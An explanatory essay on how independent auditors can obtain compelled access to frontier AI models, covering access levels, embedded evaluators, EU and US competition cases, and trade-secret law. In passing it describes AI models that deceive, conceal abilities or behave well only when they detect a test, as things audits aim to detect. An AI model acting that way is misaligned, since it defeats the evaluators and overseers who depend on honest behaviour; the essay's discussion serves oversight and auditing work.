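# Compelled data access for independent auditors of AI systems

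## What an independent auditor asks an AI developer for

Compelled access is access to data, models, documents or staff that a company must give because a law, a court or a public authority requires it. In artificial intelligence, it comes up mainly in connection with audits. Developers test their own models before release, but a growing number of outsiders also check them, and their findings depend on what the developer lets them see. An independent auditor is any person or body outside the developer that tests an AI system or checks the developer's safety claims, regardless of who pays for the work.

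Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, whose developers usually keep the inner workings private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers give more access, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms few people see. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the document doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. An auditor who wants more access than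 a developer offers therefore needs a law that requires the developer to provide it.

### What there is to ask for

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. To answer a prompt, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are called activations. The final layer gives every possible next token a score, which the software converts into a probability. Auditors usually receive the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary user sees only the finished text.

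Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how much of this machinery the auditor can reach. With black-box access the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access opens all of them, weights included, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means train it further. For the data, code, documents and internal test results that surround a model they use the term "outside-the-box access". The usual requests look like this:

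| Request | What it lets the auditor check | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API (a programming interface) | How the model responds to inputs of the auditor's choice, including attempts to draw out harmful replies | Black-box |
| Log probabilities | How likely the model was to give a different, perhaps harmful, answer from the one it gave | Grey-box |
| Internal activations | Whether the model's internal state shows something that its text does not, such as signs of lying | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full |
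| Weights | Whether further training or direct tampering brings out abilities that the model does not normally display | White-box |
| Training data | Which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, and whether test questions leaked into its training | Outside-the-box |
| Safety documents | Whether the developer's own test results and safeguards support its public claims | Outside-the-box |
| Deployment logs | What the model did in real use, for instance whether it took steps that nobody had asked for | Outside-the-box |
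| Staff interviews | Whether the company follows its written procedures in practice | Outside-the-box |

According to Brundage and colleagues, the list could also include board minutes, records of how the company allocates computing power, organisation charts and permission to attend staff meetings.

Auditors who can only query a model may still have different levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "black-box access" even when evaluators can read the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before its answer), switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies, or query a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This additional access matters because an evaluator with only the commercial product often cannot tell whether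 the model is unable to do something dangerous or merely declines to.

An API can also give auditors what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model but not copy its weights. By their account, this allows every test that full white-box access allows.

Terms for levels of access, such as "white-box" and "grey-box", have no agreed definitions, which becomes a practical problem once a contract or statute relies on them. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, "grey-box" instead means that the investigator has the logs, the prompts and the records of an agent's actions but cannot see the model's internals.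 A developer could therefore honestly promise grey-box access and deliver something the auditor did not expect.

No single item in the table is sufficient for an audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the training settings and the starting values of the weights. An auditor who sees the data but not the finished model can only guess how the model behaves. The finished model, however, reveals little about what the developer knew or intended, and under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent. Cen and Alur conclude that an audit needs at least black-box access but accept that this will not always be enough, so their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two titles suggest. How much more an audit needs is partly an empirical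 question.

Auditors also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### Who the auditor is, and who pays

The most familiar kind of auditor is a firm that the developer hires and pays, much as a company hires its financial auditor. Their contract sets the scope of the work and what the firm can see. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they feel they must be careful because they want the developer to let them back in. In the same report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the situation to the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers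 of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

A public authority can choose the expert instead. The expert then works on the authority's behalf and can use any powers the authority has. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, selected the company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models for it. Developers took part voluntarily, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, and the appointment gave Scale AI no right to demand access.

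Academic and non-profit researchers choose their own questions and do not work for the developer. Cen and Alur group them with journalists and note that such auditors sometimes never notify the company, which leaves them with very little access. Researchers who want more access may sign an agreement with the developer without accepting its money.

The newest kind of auditor is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's premises and systems for an extended period. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says such assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions saved during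 training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

An embedded evaluator's access depends on its own agreement. The non-profit laboratory Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* in November 2026. For six weeks, its staff may use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and review selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and may ask for redactions before publication. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said he would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

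"Embedded" refers to where an evaluator works, and either the developer or the evaluator may pay for that work. Anthropic directly funds the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The categories therefore overlap, and for legal purposes it helps to distinguish auditors by the source of their access. A hired firm or an embedded evaluator under a voluntary scheme gets access through a contract, while an appointed expert gets it through the authority's powers. A researcher with neither gets only what the developer volunteers, unless a statute grants more.

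### Three legal routes to access

When access to data is negotiated by contract, the developer can refuse it. Three kinds of law can sometimes compel access, and they differ in who may invoke them.

Competition law is the most general, since it applies to every industry. It normally leaves companies free to choose whom they deal with, but a dominant firm's refusal to supply an input it controls can be unlawful, and the firm can be ordered to supply it. In the EU, the rule rests on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission and national competition authorities enforce it, and anyone harmed by the refusal can also sue in a national court. In the United States, the Department of Justice and injured private parties can sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal provision against monopolisation,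 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue similar conduct under its own statute. An auditor could, in principle, bring such a case itself, but it would have to present its safety concern as a competition problem.

The second route is a sector statute, a law that imposes duties on a single industry or type of service. It may give outsiders a right to receive data or oblige companies to undergo an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, does both. The largest platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit every year, and researchers vetted by a national authority can obtain non-public platform data. The European Commission and each member state's Digital Services Coordinator enforce the act, with fines that Cen and Alur put at up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. A researcher applies to the coordinator, which sends the request to the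 platform, but the researcher cannot penalise a refusal.

A law can require an audit without specifying what the auditor may see. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per instance. But on Cen and Alur's reading, the city's rules largely do not specify how auditors access the algorithm.

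The third route is a regulator's power to investigate with the help of outside experts. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, demand access to them, and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The experts have no independent right to access, since the Commission decides whether to open an evaluation, whom to appoint and what to demand. A non-profit that suspects a problem can report it to the Commission but cannot order an evaluation.

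### The non-profit evaluator and the API: an invented case

Suppose a non-profit evaluator asks a leading developer for white-box access to its newest model. The evaluator wants to know whether the model conceals dangerous behaviour, for instance by acting harmlessly when a prompt looks like a test and differently when it looks like real work. Its staff plan to record the model's activations while it answers and look for cases where its internal state conflicts with the written answer. They would then fine-tune the model to see whether further training reveals abilities it had not shown.

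The developer offers an API that takes prompts and returns text, with no access to log probabilities, activations or fine-tuning. The evaluator may send any prompt, but there are far too many possible prompts to search, and a model that recognises when it is being tested might pass every test.

A few other facts will matter to a lawyer. The evaluator takes no money from the developer, sells nothing that competes with the model, and has no backing from a public authority. The developer has promised the evaluator nothing beyond API access, but gives its own safety researchers the access the evaluator wants.

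Real practice is similar to this invented case. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. However, METR received more than the invented evaluator, including raw chains of thought and a second version of the model that it called "railfree".

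The developer gives three reasons for offering only API access, and real developers give similar ones. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, for example, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The developer's first objection is that white-box access would expose its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable measures to protect, and the developer argues that its architecture and training methods qualify. Charnock and colleagues note that even log probabilities can let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who serves several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Two people familiar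 with Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations told Reuters in October 2026 that the companies have the same worry about embedded staff. Some legislatures have written the objection into law. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy act exempts trade secrets from what a company must disclose in its risk assessments.

The developer also worries that a member of the evaluator's staff, or a hacker who broke into the evaluator's systems, might steal the weights. Anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back. Charnock and colleagues write that even without the weights, an evaluator with access to activations and gradients (measures of how the model's output would change if its internal numbers changed) could potentially reconstruct some of them. They add that leaked details of how to bypass the model's safety filters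 would help an attacker.

The developer's remaining objection is users' privacy. Deployment logs can preserve the medical, financial and family details that people type into chatbots. Training data also contains personal details, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages of it, so the developer argues that access to the model alone could expose people who never agreed to an audit. It adds that data protection law limits what it may share with anyone. Cen and Alur note that even EU regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate under the General Data Protection Regulation.

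## 1912 to 2007: when courts order a dominant firm to share

A developer can normally refuse an evaluator white-box access because firms are free to choose whom they deal with. Ofcom's *Data, Digital Markets and Refusal to Supply* (2022), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, gives the economic reason for this freedom. A company that expects to share an asset with its rivals has less reason to build it, and the rivals have less reason to build their own if they can use the company's. Sharing can therefore help customers in the short run but harm them later, once firms invest less.

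The exception concerns a firm that controls an input and also sells a product made with it. Lawyers call the market for the input "upstream" and the market for the product "downstream". If competitors cannot make the product without the input, the firm can refuse to supply them and take the whole downstream market without offering better goods or lower prices. Such an input is an essential facility. In a 1992 decision about a ferry port, quoted in *The “Essential Facilities” Doctrine in EC Competition Law* (1999), the European Commission defined an essential facility as one "without access to which competitors cannot provide services to their customers".

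### The American cases

Dacar (2023), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine, Intellectual Property Rights, and Access to Big Data*, traces the idea to a 1912 US Supreme Court judgment. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association*, a group of railway companies had acquired the bridges and the ferry at St Louis, and no other railway could pass through the city without using them. The court held that the combination broke the Sherman Act, but it gave the owners the chance to admit every other railway on equal terms instead of breaking up the combination at once.

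*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned access to a network of power lines. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in several hundred towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns tried to set up their own distribution systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had unlawfully used its control of the lines to protect its retail monopoly.

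Neither judgment gave a general test. A federal appeals court supplied one in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), where the long-distance company MCI could not reach its customers without AT&T's local telephone networks. A plaintiff had to prove four things:

- a monopolist controls the facility;
- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor its use;
- providing it is feasible.

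In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell the smaller one its lift tickets even at full retail price. The smaller company's market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, chiefly because it had given up profitable sales for no good business reason. The Court found it unnecessary to consider whether the mountains were an essential facility.

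The Supreme Court retreated from forced sharing in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Federal telecommunications law required Verizon to open its local network to rivals. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those rivals sued, alleging that Verizon deliberately filled the rivals' orders badly. The court rejected the claim. It placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability and warned that judges who order sharing have to set prices and terms as central planners would. It also said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to recognise or reject it in this case. Dacar calls this a de facto ban, which fairly describes the effect, although the court left the doctrine formally open.

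The non-profit evaluator in the invented case would struggle to use that opening. Unlike the plaintiff in *MCI*, it does not compete with the developer. The developer also never gave it white-box access and then withdrew it, which is what the company in *Aspen Skiing* did with the joint ticket.

### The European conditions

According to Dacar, European law adopted the doctrine in the early 1970s, when it was already losing support in the United States. European courts then extended it much further. The conditions that matter for an auditor come from four judgments under what is now Article 102.

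In *Magill* (1995), a publisher wanted to print a weekly guide to all the television programmes in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each broadcaster published a guide to its own programmes and used copyright to stop anyone else from printing its weekly listings. Viewers who wanted to compare programmes had to buy every guide, as the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, later recalled in *Microsoft* (2007). The European Court of Justice, the higher court, held that refusing a copyright licence is not in itself an abuse but can become one in exceptional circumstances. It found such circumstances in *Magill* because nobody could produce a general guide without the listings, the refusal kept a new product that viewers wanted off the market, nothing justified the refusal, and it was likely to exclude all competition in television guides.

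The European Court of Justice's *Bronner* (1998) concerned *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of national circulation. Its publisher, Oscar Bronner, wanted to pay Mediaprint, whose two papers had 46.8%, to deliver *Der Standard* through the country's only nationwide early-morning home-delivery scheme. Mediaprint refused. Bronner argued that the post came too late in the day and that *Der Standard* had too few subscribers to support its own scheme.

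The court ruled for Mediaprint. It held that a refusal could be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper requesting the service, it had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable, meaning that it had no actual or potential substitute. Postal delivery and sale in shops and kiosks were substitutes, even if they were less advantageous. Bronner could not rely on its small size, because it would have had to show at least that a second scheme was not economically viable for papers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

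Advocate General Francis Jacobs, who gave the court an independent opinion before it ruled, explained why the bar should be high. In passages that *Oscar Bronner v Mediaprint (Judgment)* reproduces, he wrote that the main purpose of the rule is to protect competition, and consumers in particular, rather than individual competitors. He thought that accepting Bronner's argument would draw courts into fixing prices and conditions across large parts of the economy. The US Supreme Court raised a similar worry in *Trinko* six years later.

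*IMS Health*, decided by the European Court of Justice in 2004, was closer to a dispute about data. IMS sold figures on regional drug sales in Germany to pharmaceutical companies, arranged on a map of 1,860 areas that it called bricks. It had developed the map with suggestions from its customers and given it free to pharmacies and doctors, and the industry had built its systems around it. A former IMS manager set up a competitor, which first tried a map with 2,201 areas. Because potential customers were reluctant, the firm switched to maps very similar to those of IMS, and IMS sued for copyright infringement.

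The court left the decision to a German judge but set the conditions for finding an abuse. Refusing to share an indispensable input protected by copyright is an abuse if the refusal prevents a new product for which there is potential demand, lacks justification and excludes all competition on a secondary market. The newcomer cannot simply copy what the owner already sells. The court held that free competition outweighs the owner's rights only where the refusal holds back the secondary market to the detriment of consumers. It also accepted that customers' dependence on the map, and the cost of switching to another, could help make the map indispensable.

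IMS had never sold its map as a separate product, so the court also had to decide whether an upstream market existed. It held that a potential or even hypothetical market is enough, provided that production has two connected stages and the earlier one is indispensable to the later one.

*Microsoft* loosened these conditions. Microsoft had about 90% of the market for personal-computer operating systems and also sold operating systems for work group servers, the machines that handle shared files, printers and user accounts in an office. It refused to give rival server companies the technical specifications their products needed to work smoothly with Windows. Unlike the publisher in *Magill*, the rivals could not name a specific new product that the refusal had blocked. The Court of First Instance held that a new product "cannot be the only parameter", because the treaty also prohibits limiting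 technical development in ways that harm consumers. It accepted that the refusal discouraged rivals from developing servers with innovative features and pushed customers towards Microsoft's own.

The wording of the judgment keeps the new-product condition as one way of showing harm to consumers and adds a second, based on technical progress. Dacar goes further and writes that the court replaced the first with the second. The court was also reviewing a Commission decision and asked only whether the Commission's finding was manifestly incorrect. On the exclusion of competitors, Dacar reads the judgment as requiring the loss of all effective competition rather than all competition, so the condition could be met even if a few weak competitors survived.

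The conditions are cumulative. Dominance concerns the holder's position in the market for the input. Indispensability is stricter, because even a monopolist may control something that others can do without; Ofcom quotes a commentator who calls the combination "super-dominance". The elimination of competition concerns the downstream market. The new-product condition, which applies when the input is intellectual property, concerns what consumers lose. Objective justification is a defence, so a firm that can show a good enough reason may refuse to share even when the other conditions are met.

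In the Microsoft case, the Commission ordered the company to accept an independent monitoring trustee to check its compliance. The trustee was to have access to documents, premises, employees and source code, all at Microsoft's expense, according to Mondaq's *Microsoft loses watershed anti trust appeal*. Embedded evaluators ask for similar access today. Van Rooijen's *Court of First Instance* (2007) reports that the court annulled the article of the decision requiring the trustee. It held that the Commission could not delegate certain of its powers to the trustee and had no legal basis for making Microsoft pay, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note *Nothing New under the Sun?* So even after proving an abuse, the Commission could not use competition law to install an outside inspector on those terms.

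### Whether data can be an essential facility

Scholars disagree about how well tests made for ports and copyrights fit data. In *Economic Dependence and Data Access*, Tombal (2019) sets out the case for sharing, which is that any number of people can use the same data without depleting it, and one dataset can serve many purposes. The benefits of access are thus arguably greater, and the costs smaller, than for other goods. Ofcom cautions that collecting data costs money and that the profits from using it are not shared as easily as the data itself, so the argument about incentives to invest still applies.

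The main obstacle is proving that the data is indispensable. Tombal quotes the French and German competition authorities as saying that a competitor would have to show that the holder's data is "truly unique" and that it has no other way to get what it needs. Firms can often collect similar data themselves or buy it. *Data sharing for digital markets contestability* (Feasey and de Streel, 2020) concluded that the conditions, even when adapted, are difficult to meet for data, and that authorities had found very few refusals to share data to be abusive.

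Dacar accepts that data can be an essential facility but argues that courts should not automatically apply the *Magill* and *IMS Health* conditions to it, because copyright does not protect every dataset and data has no value until someone uses it. Ofcom also points to practical problems. Unlike a port, a dataset keeps changing, and the parties may disagree about whether the holder must hand over raw data, processed data or the conclusions drawn from it.

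A trained model avoids some of these difficulties. Another company's user data might substitute for Google's, but no other set of weights can show how a particular model behaves. An order could also identify the weights of a finished version precisely. The doubts about uniqueness are therefore weaker for an auditor than for a business that wants customer data. Most of the auditor's difficulties concern the downstream market.

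Tombal suggests another route for companies that depend on a data holder which is not dominant. Belgium, Germany and France prohibit the abuse of economic dependence, which is judged by the relationship between two businesses rather than by the whole market. He gives two American examples, in which Twitter cut off the analytics company PeopleBrowsr and LinkedIn cut off hiQ. The two companies that were cut off had built their businesses on access to the data. An evaluation firm that lost its API access might bring a similar complaint under these national laws, but the evaluator in the invented case still has its API access and wants something it has never had.

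### The evaluator's request, condition by condition

The first dispute would be about dominance. If the market is frontier models in general, several large developers compete and the evaluator would have trouble proving that any one of them is dominant. The evaluator would therefore argue that the market is narrower and covers only access to this one model for testing. Under *Bronner*, a market consists of products that buyers can use interchangeably, and an evaluator cannot examine one developer's model by studying another's. Courts have accepted markets this narrow. In *Hugin* (1979), the European Court of Justice found that a maker of cash registers was dominant in spare parts for its own machines because independent repairers could use no others, although it annulled the Commission's decision for a different reason.

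Indispensability depends on how a court describes the evaluator's business. If the business is evaluating AI models, the developer can point out that METR and others publish evaluations based on API access, and *Bronner* says that a less advantageous substitute is still a substitute. If the business is checking whether a model's internal state conflicts with its answers, an API that returns only text is no substitute at all. *Magill* supports the narrower description, since the court there looked at the business of publishing a general television guide and not at magazine publishing as a whole. The possibility of building an alternative, which sank Bronner's claim, would not hurt the evaluator: with unlimited money it could train a second model, but that would be a different model. It would still have to prove the need for each item separately, and activations may be indispensable to its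 test when a copy of the weights is not. (The Court of Justice relaxed the condition for some platforms in its 2025 ruling on Google's Android Auto.)

The evaluator also needs an upstream market in model access. Under *IMS Health* a hypothetical market is enough, even if the developer has never sold such access. O'Donoghue and Padilla dispute this reading in a textbook that Ofcom cites. They argue that a stage of production that nobody has ever sold, or would rationally sell, is merely a competitive advantage, and that the court cannot have meant that firms must share every valuable advantage. Ofcom considers a breach possible in such cases but harder to establish. The evaluator's position has improved because OpenAI already gives some embedded assessors model checkpoints and source code. The developer would struggle to argue that nobody could ever supply such things to outsiders.

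#### Audits as the downstream market

A market for AI audits plausibly exists, since Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation and the US government selected Scale AI to test models. But the developer also has to take part in that market. Dacar cites the 1997 *Ladbroke* judgment, which ruled out the doctrine where the holder of the input is not at least active downstream. A chain of Belgian betting shops wanted televised pictures of French horse races, but the French racing companies that controlled the pictures did not run betting shops in Belgium.

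A developer that tests its own models is in a similar position. It doesn't sell that testing to anyone, and when it hires an outside firm, it is a customer in the audit market. Refusing the non-profit therefore wins it no audit business. Mediaprint, by contrast, sold newspapers that competed with *Der Standard* for the same readers.

The evaluator could answer that the safety reports developers publish with their models are a rival product. A bank or hospital deciding whether to use a model may rely on the developer's report or on an independent one, and the developer gains if only its own exists. This is the most promising argument that the developer competes in the downstream market. But a court would have to treat a document that comes free with a product as a competing service, and none of the four European judgments goes that far.

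It is also doubtful that the evaluator takes part in any market. European competition law applies to "undertakings", which the European Court of Justice defined in *Höfner* (1991) as entities engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal form or funding. A non-profit can qualify if it offers services on a market. In *FENIN* (2006), however, the court held that Spanish public health bodies were not undertakings when they bought medical supplies, because they used the supplies to provide free care. An evaluator that wants model access so it can publish free reports looks similar to those bodies.

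This does not automatically excuse the developer, since Article 102 binds the dominant firm, not the party making the request. But the test in *Bronner* is whether the service is indispensable to the requester's "business", and the hypothetical evaluator has none in the usual sense. It could partly solve this problem without taking the developer's money by selling reports to insurers or to companies that deploy the model.

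#### The remaining conditions

Even if the evaluator competes with the developer, the refusal has to eliminate competition. Under *Bronner*'s wording, it might be enough that the evaluator itself cannot compete. Under *IMS Health*, the test covers the whole secondary market, where the developer can point to every evaluator it has admitted by contract. The evaluator could reply, citing *Microsoft*, that auditors whom the developer chooses and can drop do not provide effective competition. That is a fair objection to the present system, but a court would need evidence that the chosen auditors hold back.

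Favouring some evaluators over others might also count as discrimination, a separate kind of abuse. The Commission raised this point in *Bronner* because Mediaprint delivered another publisher's newspaper, but concluded that the facts did not show discrimination. Mediaprint had refused to offer Bronner home delivery unless it also bought other services, rather than offering it the same service on worse terms.

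The new-product condition suits the evaluator best. The evaluator's report would not duplicate the developer's, because a company cannot produce an independent assessment of itself. *Magill* is a close parallel if the evaluator plans to compare several developers' models, since each developer now reports on its own models much as each broadcaster listed its own programmes. If a court doubted that a report is a new product, the evaluator could instead rely on *Microsoft* and argue that refusing access slows the development of testing methods.

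The developer would then offer its justifications. Intellectual property alone is a weak one. Microsoft argued that its specifications were secret, valuable and innovative, and that sharing them would reduce its incentive to innovate. The Commission replied that a firm must support such claims with more than theory. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, the conditions for an abuse were satisfied. The risk that someone steals the weights is a more serious justification because theft could harm outsiders as well as reduce profits, but its strength depends on what the evaluator requests. Putting a copy of the weights on the evaluator's computers creates a risk that controlled access on the developer's own systems largely avoids, and the evaluator's planned tests need only controlled access.

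The evaluator's best argument combines these points. Only the developer can grant access to its model, it publishes favourable claims about that model, and its refusal prevents the one product that could test those claims. Buyers of AI services then choose between models without reliable information, which harms consumers and the developers who have invested in safety. On this view, an order to open the model for testing resembles the order in *Microsoft*, which covered interface specifications and not source code. It would leave the developer's product, customers and prices untouched, so it should do little to weaken the incentive to invest.

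The developer replies that almost none of this concerns competition between the two of them. The evaluator does not want to make a rival product, and the developer is not refusing access in order to sell more audits. If the evaluator's argument succeeded, any critic could demand the internal data of any company whose claims it wanted to check, and courts would have to decide who qualifies, what they may see and under what security. Jacobs's objection to Bronner applies even more strongly here, because judges would be regulating product safety as well as prices. The developer has the stronger argument under the law as it stood in 2007. The harm the evaluator fears falls mainly on the public, and under the EU's 2020 policy on data access, failures that competition law cannot solve are left to sector-specific law.

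## 1984 to 2026: how far trade secrets block compelled disclosure

If a legislature gave auditors the access that competition law does not, the developer would probably raise its trade-secret objection again. Trade-secret law alone gives it no right to refuse, because that law protects against misappropriation, which means obtaining, using or disclosing a secret by wrongful means such as theft or a broken promise of confidentiality. A competitor that discovers the same information independently has not misappropriated it, and neither has an official who receives it under a valid statute. The developer would need a constitutional argument to resist the statute itself. In the United States, this argument usually rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

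### Pesticide data and cigarette ingredients

The US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) settled how that rule applies to secrets a company gives to a regulator. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and had to submit the data to the government before it could sell them. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use one company's data when assessing another company's product, usually in return for compensation. It also let the public obtain most health and safety data, even if this revealed trade secrets. Monsanto sued to stop both practices.

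The court held that the Fifth Amendment protects data that counts as a trade secret under state law. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's data depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, so the outcome varied by submission date.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No confidentiality for pesticide data, although a general criminal statute punished officials for unauthorised leaks | No |
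| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company receives adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection set out in the new law | No |

Monsanto lost on the newest data because it knew the terms and submitted the data anyway to obtain a registration. Such terms need only be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto could only sue for compensation after the EPA acted, and the court set aside the injunction Monsanto had won in the lower court.

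Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data because she thought the criminal statute had given companies good reason to expect that the government would not publish their secrets. She also distinguished publication from the agency's internal use of the data, which might hurt Monsanto in the American market but not abroad. Congress had similarly distinguished between recipients in the 1978 law, which barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent and made wrongful disclosure by government contractors a crime.

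Tobacco companies won *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) in the First Circuit. Massachusetts had ordered them to list each brand's ingredients in descending order of quantity, and it planned to publish a list whenever this "could reduce risks to public health". Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, found that publication would destroy the trade secrets. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars, and he thought a merely possible health benefit could not justify such a loss. He noted that the companies already gave Texas the same kind of list in confidence and had never challenged the Texas law.

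Torruella also wrote that *Monsanto* did not save the Massachusetts law, because pesticide companies had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in exchange for their data, whereas Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product. A second judge agreed with the result but read *Monsanto* as protecting any reasonable expectation of secrecy, whatever the state's reasons, so the case produced no agreed test.

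In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court also read *Monsanto* narrowly. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that, in return, they received the right to sell the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that selling produce is not a special government benefit, and that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A disclosure duty would be easier to defend under *Monsanto* if it were part of a law that licensed frontier models because of the dangers they pose than if it were attached to the sale of any chatbot.

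Compelled entry to a developer's offices raises a separate takings problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking even though the access was not permanent. But it added that the government can generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration. A statute that forced developers to admit embedded evaluators would be safer from a takings challenge if it gave the evaluators the role of inspectors.

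### The definition and its exceptions

Most countries define trade secrets similarly because World Trade Organization members must follow the 1994 TRIPS agreement on intellectual property. Under Article 39, information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Governments must let the holder prevent others from obtaining, using or disclosing it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", which makes secrecy a matter of fair competition. When companies submit test data to get new drugs or agricultural chemicals approved, governments must also protect that data from disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to protect the data from unfair commercial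 use.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, adopts the same three-part definition. A frontier model's weights and an unpublished training method would normally qualify. A record of failed safety tests is harder to classify, because its secrecy may be valuable only because customers would otherwise buy something else, which is not what people usually mean by a competitive secret. However, the Directive's introductory recitals describe commercial value broadly enough to include information whose unlawful disclosure would harm a company's business or financial interests, so the developer could argue that the record qualifies.

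But winning that argument would not entitle it to refuse an authority. Article 1(2) leaves intact any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets, for reasons of public interest, to the public or to administrative and judicial authorities carrying out their duties. It also preserves rules that let authorities pass on information businesses have given them. Article 3(2) protects the recipient by making it lawful to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. An auditor who received model weights under a statute and kept to its limits would therefore not be misappropriating them.

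Article 5 helps people who have no such statute. The European Union requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim in four situations:

- the person was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including media freedom;
- the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest;
- workers disclosed the secret to their representatives, and the representatives needed it to do their job;
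- the person was protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

An evaluator who published evidence that a developer had lied to a regulator could rely on the second exception. American federal law is narrower. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

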